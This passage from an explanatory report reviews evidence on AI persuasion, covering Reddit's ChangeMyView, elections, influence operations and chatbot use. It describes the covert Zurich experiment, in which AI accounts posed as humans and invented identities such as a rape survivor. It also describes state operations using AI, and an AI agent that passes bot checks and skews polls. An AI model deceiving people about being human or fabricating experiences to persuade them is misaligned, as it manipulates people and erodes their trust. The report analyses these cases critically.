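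La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, ran such a detector on comments posted from 2022 to 2024 in 51 Reddit communities, including ChangeMyView. Discussion forums had the least AI text of any type of community, and their highest monthly share was 1.28%, in the politics forum. The researchers set the detector to flag only the clearest cases and ignored short comments, so these figures are probably too low. A slightly looser threshold doubled the estimated share across their sample.

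But a low share of AI-written text is also hard to distinguish from the detector's mistakes. The detector in *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (2024) wrongly flagged 1.7% of human-written Reddit text. It flagged about 1.3% of posts from January to November 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and somewhat more later.

Evidence from 2026 doesn't point to a large influx of AI comments either, though it provides little direct information about ChangeMyView. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) examined 223,775 comments from 149 communities and found that AI text had not grown faster in communities where people ask for information than in others. That comparison would not detect an equal rise everywhere. One of the paper's two detectors could also reliably recognise only GPT-4o in comments, so text from other models may have gone undetected.

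At these levels, AI-written comments counted as human would barely change an average, and they would make AI's lead look smaller than it is. Suppose people win deltas with 3% of their comments and AI with 9%. If 1% of the supposedly human comments are AI-written, the measured human rate will be 3.06%, and AI will still appear almost three times as persuasive. If 10% are AI-written, the measured human rate will be 3.6%, and AI will appear two and a half times as persuasive.

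AI-written comments could distort comparisons with the best human persuaders much more than comparisons with typical users. La Cava and colleagues found that about 2% of active users produced all the AI text they detected. In discussion communities, the flagged comments averaged 419 words, against 253 for the others, and longer replies tend to earn more deltas. A few heavy users of chatbots could therefore hold a sizeable share of the top places on the leaderboard, and researchers would count them as human experts.

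The known contamination includes 1,783 AI comments that the Zurich team posted on the forum between November 2024 and March 2025, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. A human baseline drawn from those months should exclude them. The released collection analysed in *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) has only 1,532 comments, so a filter based on it could miss about 250. Older data avoids the problem, but the comparison is then with people who argued a decade ago in a much smaller forum. Language models may also have been trained on those old threads, including the winning replies.

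### What needs random assignment

The archive of deltas is good evidence about which kinds of comment succeed with people who invite disagreement. Researchers can use it to see which of two similar replies to the same post did better, and to find ideas to test elsewhere. Finding out whether AI persuades these posters better than people do requires random assignment. With the forum's permission, researchers could prepare a human reply and an AI reply to each new post and publish one at random, keeping the timing and type of account the same for both kinds of reply. They could also privately ask posters to rate their view before the discussion, after it and a month later, to distinguish posters who only conceded a point from those who changed their minds.

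With about 480 posts, a study would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the delta rate from 3% to 9%. Detecting a rise to only 4.5% with the same reliability would take about 5,000 posts, or eight months' worth at the forum's average pace in Tan and colleagues' data.

Even that experiment would not show how many posters the AI persuaded whom nobody else would have. Suppose 30 out of 100 posters award a delta in ordinary threads. An AI then joins the next 100 threads and wins 10 deltas, but the number of posters who award at least one rises only to 33. The other seven posters who gave the AI a delta would have been persuaded by another commenter anyway. To measure the increase of three, researchers would have to keep the AI out of a random half of threads and compare how many posters in each half changed their minds. Detecting a difference that small would take about 7,500 posts.

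## The University of Zurich experiment on ChangeMyView

Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on ChangeMyView and counted how many won deltas. The posters were not paid, had chosen the topics themselves and didn't know they were in a study, so the experiment avoids some of the main objections to survey experiments. The team reported that its AI was three to six times as persuasive as people. But after the forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, the team decided not to publish a full paper. The main account of the results is an extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*, written while the experiment was still running.

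### From a new post to an AI comment

For each new post, a model checked whether someone could answer it using only knowledge from before 2024, since the models writing the replies might lack information about later events. Software then randomly assigned the post to one of three conditions, balancing the conditions by topic and readability.

In the generic condition, the models saw only the post. In the personalised condition, they also received another model's guesses of the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, based on the poster's last 100 posts and comments. The team used a combination of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B for both conditions. In the community-aligned condition, it used a version of GPT-4o that it had fine-tuned on comments that had won deltas.

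The system wrote 16 drafts for each post, and another model picked the winner in a knockout tournament. One of the team's accounts then posted the winning draft after a random delay of at least ten minutes, and usually not much longer. People on the forum don't normally write 16 replies and post the best. Because of this selection, the study tested a system for producing comments more than a typical reply from any one model.

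The AI also rarely commented more than once in a thread. Reddit later allowed the moderators to release AI comments, including 1,532 from 1,515 threads, with a median length of 226 words. The posters were mostly reacting to one short text, whereas participants in the expert study typically received six AI replies of nearly 300 words each.

### What the team reported

| Who wrote the comments | Delta rate | 95% range | Percentile among experienced human persuaders |
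|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised AI | 18.0% | 13% to 25% | 98th |
| Generic AI | 16.8% | 12% to 23% | 96th |
| Community-aligned AI | 9.0% | 5% to 14% | 75th |
| People on the forum | 2.7% | 2% to 3% | |

The last column compares each AI's average with the delta rates of individual users who had posted at least 30 comments in the previous year and earned at least 30 deltas before that. The team wrote that its personalised AI was approaching thresholds that experts associate with existential risk from AI. That claim goes far beyond the evidence, because winning deltas from people who asked for counterarguments is a very narrow skill.

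The comparisons between the three AI conditions are the most reliable part of the study, because the team randomly assigned posts to them. Personalised comments did only 1.2 percentage points better than generic ones. The published rates are consistent with groups of about 160 posts each, so the true effect of personalisation could be anything from a loss of 7 points to a gain of nearly 10. The *Science* study, with a far larger sample, also found very little benefit from tailoring arguments to people.

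Training a model on winning comments seems to have made it less persuasive, since the community-aligned AI won deltas about half as often as the generic one. It may have learned human habits that weaken arguments. But the team used different models in the two conditions, so the difference may have come from Claude or Llama writing better replies than GPT-4o. The moderators raised a similar concern about using several models.

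### Was the AI three to six times as persuasive as people?

The random assignment didn't cover the comparison with people, because the team never randomly assigned posts to get a human or an AI reply. The 2.7% is the delta rate for ordinary commenters, who chose which posts to answer, when to answer and how much effort to put in. The AI usually commented once on each post, soon after the post appeared.

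In the invented threads used earlier to illustrate timing and crowding, an account that always replied early, and only once per thread, looked more than two and a half times as persuasive as the average person without writing any better. The Zurich team adjusted for the time between a post and each comment and reported that the AI's lead remained, but the abstract gives no adjusted figures. The team also found consistent results across topics and reading levels. The abstract doesn't mention adjusting for the number of competing replies.

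The team's decision to have the AI skip posts that required recent knowledge may have favored the AI, since those posts may be harder to argue with and the abstract doesn't make clear whether the human rate skips them too. Another choice favored the humans. The team counted a human comment as a success if a delta appeared anywhere in the discussion beneath it, even if somebody else had earned it. The comparison with experienced persuaders also makes it less likely that timing explains everything, because these users presumably know the value of replying early, though they can't have been early in every thread.

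The AI commented on 1,061 posts, but the team discarded more than half of them (583) because they had since been deleted, and analysed only the remaining 478. Posters who lose interest in a discussion may be more likely to delete it and less likely to award a delta. If so, leaving out their posts would raise the delta rate for both AI and human commenters. The comparison would still be reasonably fair if the team also excluded deleted posts when calculating the human rate, but the abstract doesn't specify whether they did.

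The comparison with humans is least favourable to the AI if none of the deleted posts contained a delta for it and the human rate already includes deleted posts. The published rates imply about 70 deltas in the analysed posts, so the comparison can be recalculated under these assumptions.

| Which AI comments count | Deltas | Delta rate | Compared with the human rate of 2.7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those on the 478 analysed posts | about 70 | 14.6% | 5.4 times as high |
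| Those on all 1,061 posts, with every deleted post as a failure | about 70 | 6.6% | 2.4 times as high |
| All 1,783 comments disclosed later | 137 | 7.7% | 2.8 times as high |

In the worst case, the AI's overall rate remains clearly above the human rate, but the community-aligned AI's rate would fall to about 4%, too close to the human 2.7% to distinguish with so few deltas. If the human rate also excludes deleted posts, and they were just as common there, the same correction would lower the human rate by the same proportion, and the AI's overall rate would again be more than five times as high.

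The last row uses totals reported by The Decoder. These totals cover a different set of comments, so their similarity to the worst case doesn't confirm that case. If the 70 deltas from the analysed posts are among the 137 in those totals, the other 1,305 comments received 67, a rate of 5.1%. That is about a third of the rate in the analysed posts, but still nearly twice the human rate.

Some of those other comments may have been invisible. *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025), in the Washington Post, reports that the team told users it had tried to launch 34 accounts, but 21 were soon "shadow banned", which hides an account's posts from everyone else on the forum. Hidden comments can't win deltas, so including any of them makes the AI look less persuasive than it was.

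The AI probably won deltas at two to five times the rate of the average human comment. It's much less clear how much of this lead came from better arguments. An advantage from timing and crowding as large as the one in the invented threads could explain all of a 2.4-fold lead, but only about half of a 5.4-fold lead. The study is fairly good evidence that an automated account can do well on this forum, but weak evidence that its replies would beat human replies made to the same posts at the same time.

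### Did anyone notice?

The team reported that users never raised concerns that AI had written its comments, and took this as a sign that AI accounts could blend into online communities. But Reddit users have little to gain from accusing someone of using AI, and a suspicious user might well have kept quiet to avoid breaking the forum's Rule 3. When the moderators revealed the experiment, they had to explain that discussing the fake accounts wouldn't break that rule.

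The team planned to delete any comment that explicitly mentioned being AI-generated and discard the post, according to its pre-analysis plan, which the political scientist Munger quotes in *do not worry about ethical implications*. The shadow bans also suggest that the accounts had more trouble avoiding detection by Reddit than by its users, although the reason for the bans isn't public.

### Invented lives

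Many of the AI comments included false personal stories. One account claimed to have been a surrogate mother when arguing against a ban on paid surrogacy, and another described itself as a male survivor of statutory rape. Others posed as doctors, lawyers and veterans. A member of the team reviewed each comment for harm and evidently didn't consider stories like these too harmful to post.

Kokil Jaidka and Saifuddin Ahmed studied the 1,532 released comments in *How Far Did They Go?*, published in 2026. They used a language model, Llama 3.3, to label the contents of each comment, and found that 42.9% claimed a personal identity, such as a profession, a nationality or an experience of trauma, and 64.7% appealed to first-hand experience. All these claims were false, because an AI wrote the comments.

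Jaidka and Ahmed checked 100 of the identity labels and found no systematic errors. Their figure of 46.1% for comments that "targeted" the other person's identity is harder to interpret, because many of these comments may have been about a social group rather than the poster. The figure is supposed to cover only references to the poster's own characteristics, but one published example was included because it mentions teenagers and another because it mentions Abrahamic faiths.

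Jaidka and Ahmed also compared the AI's style with earlier research on human comments from the forum. Most human counterarguments in that research made no claim to authority, while about three-quarters of the AI comments cited an outside source such as a law or a study. The AI comments were also more adversarial, and 93.3% of them contained some disagreement or correction. But the human comments came from other threads, so different topics may explain part of the difference. They call for a comparison within the same threads.

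Personal stories might explain the deltas better than the arguments do. Jaidka and Ahmed didn't test this, since they studied only the text of the comments and not which ones won deltas. For a rough estimate, suppose that comments without an invented identity did no better than people, at 2.7%. For the AI to reach its overall rate of 7.7%, comments with an invented identity would need a delta rate of about 14%, five times as high. To reach the 14.6% in the analysed posts, they would need about 30%.

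An effect that large seems unlikely. Posing as a teacher made no detectable difference for the chatbot that Chen and colleagues tested. But that experiment is a limited guide, because a teacher with an opinion on tuition fees is much less striking than a rape survivor in a discussion of sexual violence. The doorstep canvassers who lastingly reduced prejudice also relied on personal stories.

Biography and argument are also hard to separate. If someone believes that surrogacy always exploits women, a surrogate mother who was glad she did it is a counterexample that a reasonable person should take seriously. A poster who changes their mind because of her story has responded sensibly to evidence, even if the AI made it up. Some of the AI's success may therefore have come from its freedom to invent whatever evidence would help. Human commenters can lie too, but most presumably do so less often.

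The Decoder suggests that the false identities were part of the personalised condition. But they appeared in more than a third of all comments, so if the three conditions were about equally common, some must have appeared in the other conditions too. The generic AI's similar success doesn't show whether false stories made comments more persuasive, since its comments may have contained just as many of them. Nobody outside the team can check, because the released data doesn't show which condition or model produced each comment.

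If researchers could match the released comments to their deltas, they could compare the 657 in which the AI claimed an identity with the 875 in which it didn't. They would have a good chance of detecting a difference of about 4 percentage points. But the AI may have claimed identities more often on personal subjects, where posters could be easier or harder to persuade for other reasons. A proper test would have barred the AI from inventing experiences in a random half of its comments, which would also have removed one of the worst features of the experiment from that half.

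### The dispute over consent

The team contacted the moderators in March 2025, after it had finished posting. It admitted breaking the forum's ban on AI-generated comments and apologised, but argued that the importance of the subject justified it. The moderators complained to the university and then told their users on 26 April in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025). They called the experiment psychological manipulation of people who had come to talk with other humans. They asked the university to apologise publicly, review how the study had gained approval, and commit to having researchers get moderators' permission before interacting with users. They also wanted the results to stay unpublished, so that other researchers would have less reason to try the same thing.

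Reddit sided with the moderators. Its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The company banned the accounts and said it was preparing formal legal demands.

The university's ethics committee had warned the team that the study would be exceptionally challenging, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The committee advised the team to justify its approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules in full. This advice was not legally binding. After the moderators complained, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, but it considered the risks minimal and thought suppressing the results would be disproportionate. It later promised stricter reviews and said the researchers had decided for themselves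 not to publish.

The researchers argued that they couldn't learn how people respond to hidden AI persuasion if those people knew about it. Malicious users won't ask for consent, and participants in a paid study may behave differently because they know somebody is watching. The team also called its activity negligible, at 10 to 15 comments a day on a forum that gets about 7,000. The researchers have remained anonymous. One told a colleague that they were receiving dozens of death threats, according to The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025).

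The argument about realism has some merit, since the warnings in Orchinik and Rand's experiments removed between a quarter and a half of a chatbot's effect. It might justify hiding which comments came from an AI, but it doesn't explain why the AI needed to pose as a trauma counsellor. It also doesn't explain why, according to the moderators, the team switched from the "values based arguments" that the ethics committee had reviewed to personalised ones without going back to the committee. In its instructions for profiling posters, the team also told the model, falsely, that these users had given informed consent and agreed to donate their data.

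The university's claim of minimal risk is also hard to assess. The abstract mentions no follow-up with the posters, so we can't tell from it how they felt after confiding in an invented survivor, or whether they kept a belief that rested on a made-up story. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, raised a separate concern about the forum. In comments quoted by Retraction Watch, she asked whether people would still trust that they were talking with humans. If they don't, a small number of AI comments could damage the forum well beyond the threads they appeared in.

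The deception also produced less knowledge than it could have. The team could have randomly assigned some posts to human writers using the same kind of accounts and the same delays, which would have fixed the biggest weakness in its comparison with people. That design would have been just as covert, so ethical caution doesn't explain the weakness.

The dispute made the evidence harder to use because, without a full paper, readers have to take the team's word that its controls worked. Peer reviewers would probably have asked for the adjusted results, the number of deleted posts in each condition and the exact sample behind the human rate. Philosopher Christian Tarsney told The Atlantic that the general finding fits laboratory experiments in which AI was more persuasive than most people. That makes the finding more believable, but the Reddit study adds little to those experiments unless its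 own comparison is sound.

### Experiments with permission

Researchers can study some of the Zurich team's questions without hiding the experiment from participants' communities. Everyone in the expert study by Hackenburg and colleagues gave informed consent, without knowing whether their partner would be a person or a machine. That study compares AI with people much more cleanly than the Reddit study does, though it used paid participants.

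Testing replies away from the forum avoids deceiving anyone, but it measures onlookers' judgments rather than whether the poster's view changes. The crowdworkers in *I understand your perspective* judged the AI reply more likely than the delta-winning human one to change the poster's view in 83% of cases. One of the models was Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, which was small even by 2023 standards. It would be surprising if such a model were that much better than people who had already changed the poster's view, so the result may reflect what onlookers like to read more than what persuades posters.

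Researchers who want permission for a field experiment on ChangeMyView would have to start by asking the moderators. The moderators have said they would have refused the Zurich study, but they also told Retraction Watch that they are happy to help researchers who approach them first. They pointed to a list of studies in which the forum had taken part. They objected to researchers manipulating users instead of observing them, so they may be open to negotiating an experiment that users can choose to join.

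The Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025) calls the Zurich experiment unethical and proposes community-led experiments as an alternative. A reader of Retraction Watch's report, drawing on the ethicist Sissela Bok, suggested that researchers ask a community in advance whether it accepts this general type of deception, without revealing the details of each study. The reader expected most members to refuse.

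Researchers could also ask individual posters for consent. Those who agreed would know that some replies over the next few months might come from an AI, but not which ones, and researchers would explain the study fully at the end. The AI would follow the same rules as everyone else and wouldn't invent a life story. Knowing about the study would probably make people warier of every reply, so both delta rates might fall. The comparison would still be fair, because the wariness would apply equally to human and AI replies.

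The main practical problem is finding enough volunteers. If one poster in ten agreed to take part, collecting the 480 or so posts needed to detect a rise in the delta rate from 3% to 9% would take about eight months at the pace in Tan and colleagues' data. Posters who volunteer may be more open to AI than others, so the study would need to compare them with those who decline. But it could survey volunteers about their opinions, which the Zurich team couldn't do without revealing itself.

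## Evidence from elections

People who argue that AI did or didn't sway an election usually cite one of three kinds of evidence: survey experiments run during the campaign, counts of the AI-made material that campaigns and covert operations put out, or figures on how many voters consulted a chatbot. Only the experiments measure whether anyone's opinion changed, and none of the three measures changes in how people voted.

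### The same voters before and after the 2024 election

Lin and colleagues tested chatbots during three national campaigns. Their participants were hearing real campaign messages at the time, which makes prior exposure and competing arguments more realistic. But these were still survey experiments, because the researchers recruited people to have the conversations.

Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, tested whether AI could protect people against false rumours of election fraud by refuting them in advance, which psychologists call prebunking. The Caltech-led team had the polling company YouGov survey 5,432 registered American voters in the 12 days before voting ended in the 2024 presidential election, and 4,385 of them answered again one to three weeks later.

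The researchers randomly assigned each person a rumour about either non-citizens voting or dead people being on the voter rolls. The treatment group got a rebuttal from GPT-4o, while the control group got AI-written material on other voting matters. About nine in ten people received this material in a scripted chat and the rest as an article. Everyone then read two real articles promoting the rumours, and rated their agreement with the rumours and their confidence in the national vote count.

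| Effect of the rebuttals, on a 0–10 scale | Before the election | After the election |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the rumours on the assigned topic | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Agreement with the rumours on the other topic | −0.48 | −0.44 |
| Confidence in the national count | +0.16 | +0.08 (not distinguishable from zero) |

The effect of 0.32 here equals 3.2 points on a 0–100 scale, much smaller than the 13.9 points in the expert study, but these participants heard the other side within minutes. In the control group, agreement with the rumours rose by 0.19 after people read the articles, while in the treatment group it fell by 0.13, so more than half of the effect came from preventing a rise.

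Oddly, the rebuttals worked better on the topic they didn't cover. The articles may have reduced the effect on the assigned topic, since nobody read articles promoting the other one. Participants may also have guessed that the researchers wanted them to doubt fraud claims in general. The results are less secure than the sample size suggests, because about a third of the randomly assigned participants dropped out or gave answers that YouGov rejected.

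After Donald Trump won, Republicans' confidence in the count rose by about one point relative to other voters, roughly six times the AI's initial effect. Voters tend to trust a count more when their side wins. Without a control group, a researcher who saw that Republicans were more confident a fortnight after talking with a chatbot could easily have credited the chatbot with the effect of Trump's victory.

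### How much AI-made content people found in 2024

Before 2024, many commentators expected deepfakes, realistic fake recordings of real people, to disrupt elections around the world. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, argue that this didn't happen. They collected counts from many countries, including these:

| Place | What was counted | AI-made share or number |
|---|---|---|
| India | 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages | about 1% |
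| Bangladesh | Content examined by fact-checkers | 1.9% deepfakes |
| Meta's platforms, worldwide | Fact-checked misinformation during elections | under 1% |
| United States | Election misinformation tracked by the News Literacy Project | about 6% |
| United Kingdom | Viral AI disinformation or deepfakes | 16 cases |
| European Union and France | Viral AI disinformation or deepfakes | 11 cases |

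These audits are good evidence that deepfakes made up little of the false content people noticed, but weaker evidence about AI in general. They count items rather than views, so a video with ten million viewers counts the same as one with ten thousand. Fact-checkers choose what to check, and they can spot a fake video much more easily than a paragraph written by a language model. The audits also exclude private conversations with chatbots.

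Knowing how many people a message reached doesn't show how many it influenced. Calvet-Bademunt, writing for The Future of Free Speech, reports that up to 20,000 voters in New Hampshire received calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting. If one in a hundred had stayed home as a result, up to 200 votes would have been lost, but the number of calls doesn't show whether that happened.

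In Slovakia, a fake recording of a pro-European candidate apparently discussing electoral fraud went viral two days before the 2023 election, which a pro-Russian candidate won. Simon and Altay think distrust of institutions and sympathy for Russia probably explain both the recording's popularity and the result. This is plausible, but there was no control group of voters kept from hearing the recording, so showing that it had no effect is as hard as showing that it decided the election.

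Campaigns also used AI openly. Parties in India, which has more than 22 languages, used it to translate messages, and both main candidates in Argentina used it to make flattering pictures of themselves and mocking ones of each other. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, two researchers at Harvard, held a similar view, according to Schneier on Security's *Researchers Find Some Worry, Some Hope for AI in Democracy* (2024). They knew of no election that deepfakes had decided, and thought AI had mattered most as a tool for mass communication.

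### Does the case against alarm hold up?

AI-made falsehoods can change an election only if someone produces them, voters notice them, and those voters change their minds. Simon and Altay examine each of these conditions.

They accept that AI makes convincing falsehoods cheaper to produce, and that this probably helps liars more than newspapers. But they argue that falsehoods were never scarce, since anyone can lie or take a photograph out of context, and people who want such material already have more than they can read. This argument is strong for fake news but weak for chatbots, which can persuade without falsehoods and can spend ten minutes answering a voter's own objections. Such conversations used to be scarce because a campaign had to pay or recruit a person to hold them.

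The premise about attention is the weakest part of the alarmist case. Most people get their news from a few sources they trust, and new material has to compete with everything else on their screens. The poor response to the unpaid Meta campaign supports Simon and Altay on this point. Their argument is weaker for assistants that people open themselves. They reply that few people rely on AI for news, citing surveys in which 5% of respondents had used it to get the latest news in 2024 and 7% in 2025. Simon and Altay expect that share to keep rising, however.

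On persuasion, Simon and Altay rely largely on the poor record of political advertising. In one experiment, researchers removed political advertisements from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 US election and detected no effect on turnout or on how people felt about the candidates. But Simon and Altay wrote in July 2025, before the *Science* and *Nature* papers and the expert study. They quote a review that called the persuasive effects of language models small, which no longer fairly describes the survey results. Their warning that researchers paid the participants in such studies still applies.

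They also doubt that AI can gain much by tailoring messages to individuals, because campaigns have patchy data on voters and past attempts had little success. The tiny benefit of tailoring in the *Science* study supports their view.

Their argument about AI companions is less convincing. They point out that people rarely change their politics to match a romantic partner's, and ask why a chatbot would do any better. But they also cite evidence that people tend to choose partners who already agree with them, which leaves little to change. People presumably pay less attention to politics when choosing an assistant than when choosing a partner.

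Some harms wouldn't appear in measures of support for a candidate. Simon and Altay describe a small German experiment in which seeing deepfakes made people trust all kinds of media less, even after they learned the recordings were fake. A politician could also dismiss a genuine recording as AI-made. Simon and Altay accept that this risk is real but doubt that the excuse works much better than ordinary lying.

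They also argue that AI can't have had much effect because campaigns hardly used it to persuade. A report by Higher Ground Labs, a group aligned with the Democrats, found that most campaign teams used AI for small jobs such as drafting emails, and that many staff didn't know how to do more. This is a good reason to doubt that AI persuasion changed the results in 2024. It gives little reassurance about later elections, because staff can learn and few campaigns have tested whether AI persuasion works. Linzer and Harper (2025), in *Countdown to the Midterms*, likewise warn against mistaking the lack of a catastrophe in 2024 for stability.

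### Covert operations and their audiences

AI companies publish reports on people who misuse their models, including governments that try to influence foreign publics. *Can AI persuade us?*, by Hinds, Bocheva and Hajszan, describes one case from these reports in which accounts linked to China used AI to write divisive posts for both sides of the political spectrum. If the two sets of posts worked equally well, they might have made people angrier without changing either side's share of the vote.

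An AI company can see what an operation asked its model to write, but knows much less about who read the result. Likes and shares are a poor guide, because an operation can generate them with its own fake accounts. In an October 2024 report, *Influence and cyber operations: an update*, OpenAI wrote that it had disrupted more than 20 deceptive operations that year, and that the election-related ones had not gone viral or built lasting audiences. This fits the other evidence from 2024, but OpenAI could report only on the operations it caught, and it has an interest in finding that they achieved little.

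*Generative propaganda* (2025), by Morgan Wack and colleagues, examines a propaganda website with ties to Russia. After the site began using AI, it published more articles on a wider range of subjects. In the researchers' survey experiment, the AI-assisted articles were about as persuasive as the older ones.

Publishing more articles increases a site's influence only if the extra articles attract new readers or suit the existing ones better. Suppose a site has 1,000 regular readers who each have time for three articles a day. Their reading will total 3,000 article reads a day whether the site publishes 10 articles or 25. A survey experiment can't show whether the extra articles would attract new readers or suit existing ones better, because researchers give participants the articles to read.

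### Campaigns that use AI to text voters

American campaigns send billions of text messages each election cycle, and AI can now answer the people who reply. Hackenburg and colleagues write that political campaigns and covert operations reportedly use AI to hold text conversations. Their sources include a July 2026 report by the American broadcaster NPR and a case study of a Wisconsin Supreme Court election. The case study is on the website of Convos, which appears to supply this kind of service.

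A supplier has an incentive to describe its work as a success, and the number of replies it receives measures audience rather than persuasion. The people who reply, like those who clicked the link in the library town, are also more likely to be supporters already. The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 have not taken place as of early October, but they will probably lead suppliers to make many more such claims of success.

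A campaign could run a randomized test of its AI texts at little extra cost. Suppose it texts a million voters and 10,000 reply. It could let the AI argue with a random 5,000 of them and send the other 5,000 a short thank-you. American states record who voted, so the campaign could compare turnout in the two groups without a survey. It would have a good chance of detecting a difference of about 3 percentage points. It would need a survey to find out whether anyone had switched sides.

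### Voters who ask a chatbot

Many more people ask an AI assistant for political information than reply to a campaign's chatbot. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, surveyed 2,499 people in Britain around the general election of July 2024. Most of the team worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. In the week before the election, 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot to look for political information relevant to their choice. Among chatbot users, the share was 32%.

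That 13% is more than 30 times the share of accounts that replied to the unpaid Meta advertisement. But it is self-reported and includes anyone who looked something up, however briefly. Simon and Altay cite an international survey from 2024 in which only 7% of people used AI for news and information about politics. The surveys covered different countries and asked different questions, and people probably look for more political information just before they vote.

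Much of what people ask AI about politics has little to do with choosing a candidate. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examined conversations about subjects such as taxes, courts, war and public services. Looking for information, writing and working on documents made up 89.5% of requests. This definition of political conversation includes asking for help with a government form, which is unlikely to change someone's opinion of a politician.

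Luettgau and colleagues also ran randomised trials with 2,858 people to compare chatbots with ordinary internet searches. Participants rated their belief in true and false statements about political issues, researched some of those issues, and then rated the statements again. According to the UK AI Security Institute, belief in the true statements rose and belief in the false ones fell by almost exactly the same amount with either tool. The result held for all four issues, and even when the researchers had told the chatbot to be persuasive.

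These results are compatible with the experiments in which chatbots changed people's opinions by 10 points or more, because a person can learn accurate facts from a one-sided advocate. Someone who hears five true statements about the drawbacks of immigration and none about its benefits will do better on a test of facts, and may also become more hostile to immigration. The trials are therefore reassuring about whether chatbots misinform people, but much less informative about whether they change which policies or parties people support.

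The results also depend on which questions are asked and what the chatbot is compared with. In February 2024, journalists at Proof News and researchers in Princeton asked five AI models about the US election and found that the answers were often inaccurate. Simon and Altay report somewhat better results from a similar test before the British election. Tappin describes a 2026 review in which chatbots sometimes left people with less accurate beliefs than expert-written scientific information did. An assistant may be a fair substitute for a search engine but a poor one for an official voting guide.

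Hinds and colleagues report that conversations with AI can shift people's views, and their confidence in those views, even when persuasion isn't the system's explicit aim. These shifts could affect an election only if they favoured one side.

Based on the British figures, if 13% of voters consult chatbots, the answers would have to move those voters by an average of about 7.7 points towards the same party to raise its national support by 1 point. Chatbots that openly argued for Harris or Trump in the American experiment had a smaller effect than that, so it would be surprising if ordinary answers had such a large effect by accident. A smaller shift is more plausible. For example, a 1-point shift among users would raise the party's national support by 0.13 points.

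Simon and Altay concede that a company might politically bias its own assistant, but they expect that people would notice all but the subtlest attempts. They may be right if researchers regularly ask each assistant the same political questions and publish how the answers change. Election results would not reveal a bias with an effect of 0.13 points.

### Asking Grok in the middle of an argument

On the social network X, anyone can bring an AI into a public argument by tagging Grok, an assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI. *Fact-check?* (2026) cites a count of 1,555,275 English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and a rival assistant, Perplexity, between February and September 2025, or about 6,400 a day. People who asked Grok were more likely to be Republicans, and people who asked Perplexity were more likely to be Democrats. If the two assistants gave systematically different answers,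 each might mostly influence the party whose members use it more.

*Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) studied a random sample of 169,137 requests and replies from Grok's first three months on X. An AI model sorted them by subject and purpose, and 38% concerned politics. Users most often wanted information (37%) or asked whether something was true (18%). In another 13% of requests, they were debating. About three-quarters of users asked Grok only once during the study, which suggests many were just trying it out.

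Grok's typical reply had 44 views and no likes, although some replies had far larger audiences. Its main advantage was speed, as it typically answered in under three minutes. X also has Community Notes, which are corrections written by users that become public if people who usually disagree rate them as helpful. For 86% of the posts in the sample that eventually got a public note, somebody had asked Grok before the note appeared.

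On 188 posts, these early answers from a version of Grok agreed with professional fact-checkers 57.9% of the time, nearly as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another (59.3%). Agreement was low mostly because it is hard to give a simple verdict on many political posts.

Bobek and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone changed their mind, and this is hard to guess because people ask for different reasons. Someone who wants to know whether a post is true may accept Grok's answer, but someone who tags Grok under an opponent's post may only want support for their side of the argument. *Fact-check?* notes that some users do it to mock the person who posted. The opponent then gets an answer they didn't ask for in public, where it is hard to admit a mistake.

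Grok could also make a correction feel less personal. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (2026) compares 50 corrections that people made with Grok's help and 50 that they made themselves, all of which had received a reply. That may be enough to compare how people respond, but it leaves out everyone who read a correction and accepted or ignored it without replying. X could learn much more by hiding some of Grok's answers from a random half of readers and comparing what the two halves later shared.

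### Why a normal-looking result proves little

Suppose 1% of voters talk with a campaign's chatbot, and each conversation raises the voter's chance of supporting the campaign by 10 percentage points. The campaign's overall support will rise by 0.1 points. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points from chance alone, and reducing it to 0.1 points would take about 960,000 respondents. Even a poll that large would not show how many people would have supported the campaign without the chatbot.

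Simon and Altay argue that if AI had swayed voters on a large scale, there would probably have been signs of it, such as discrepancies in the polls. But polls already reflect any persuasion that happened before they were taken. If chatbots had won over 5% of voters in September, the October polls would have recorded those voters' new preference, and the election result would have matched the polls. Persuasion would create a gap only if it came after the last polls, or if people hid their change of mind from pollsters.

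AI may also make polls less reliable. 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections* reports that Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built an AI agent that answers online surveys. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attempts to detect automated answers, and a user could instruct it to push a poll's results in a chosen direction. Survey experiments on persuasion with paid participants have the same weakness, since some of the participants who appear persuaded could be AI agents.

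An ordinary election result rules out some extreme claims. If analysts would notice an unexplained shift of 3 points, chatbots can't have raised one party's support by 10 points among 30% of voters. But if chatbots had raised a party's support by 10 points among the 13% of British voters who consulted them, that party would have gained only 1.3 points overall, which analysts could easily have attributed to a good campaign or a polling error.

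An effect can be too small to detect and still matter. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of nearly 6 million. In an electorate of that size, a gain of 0.1 percentage points is about 6,000 votes.
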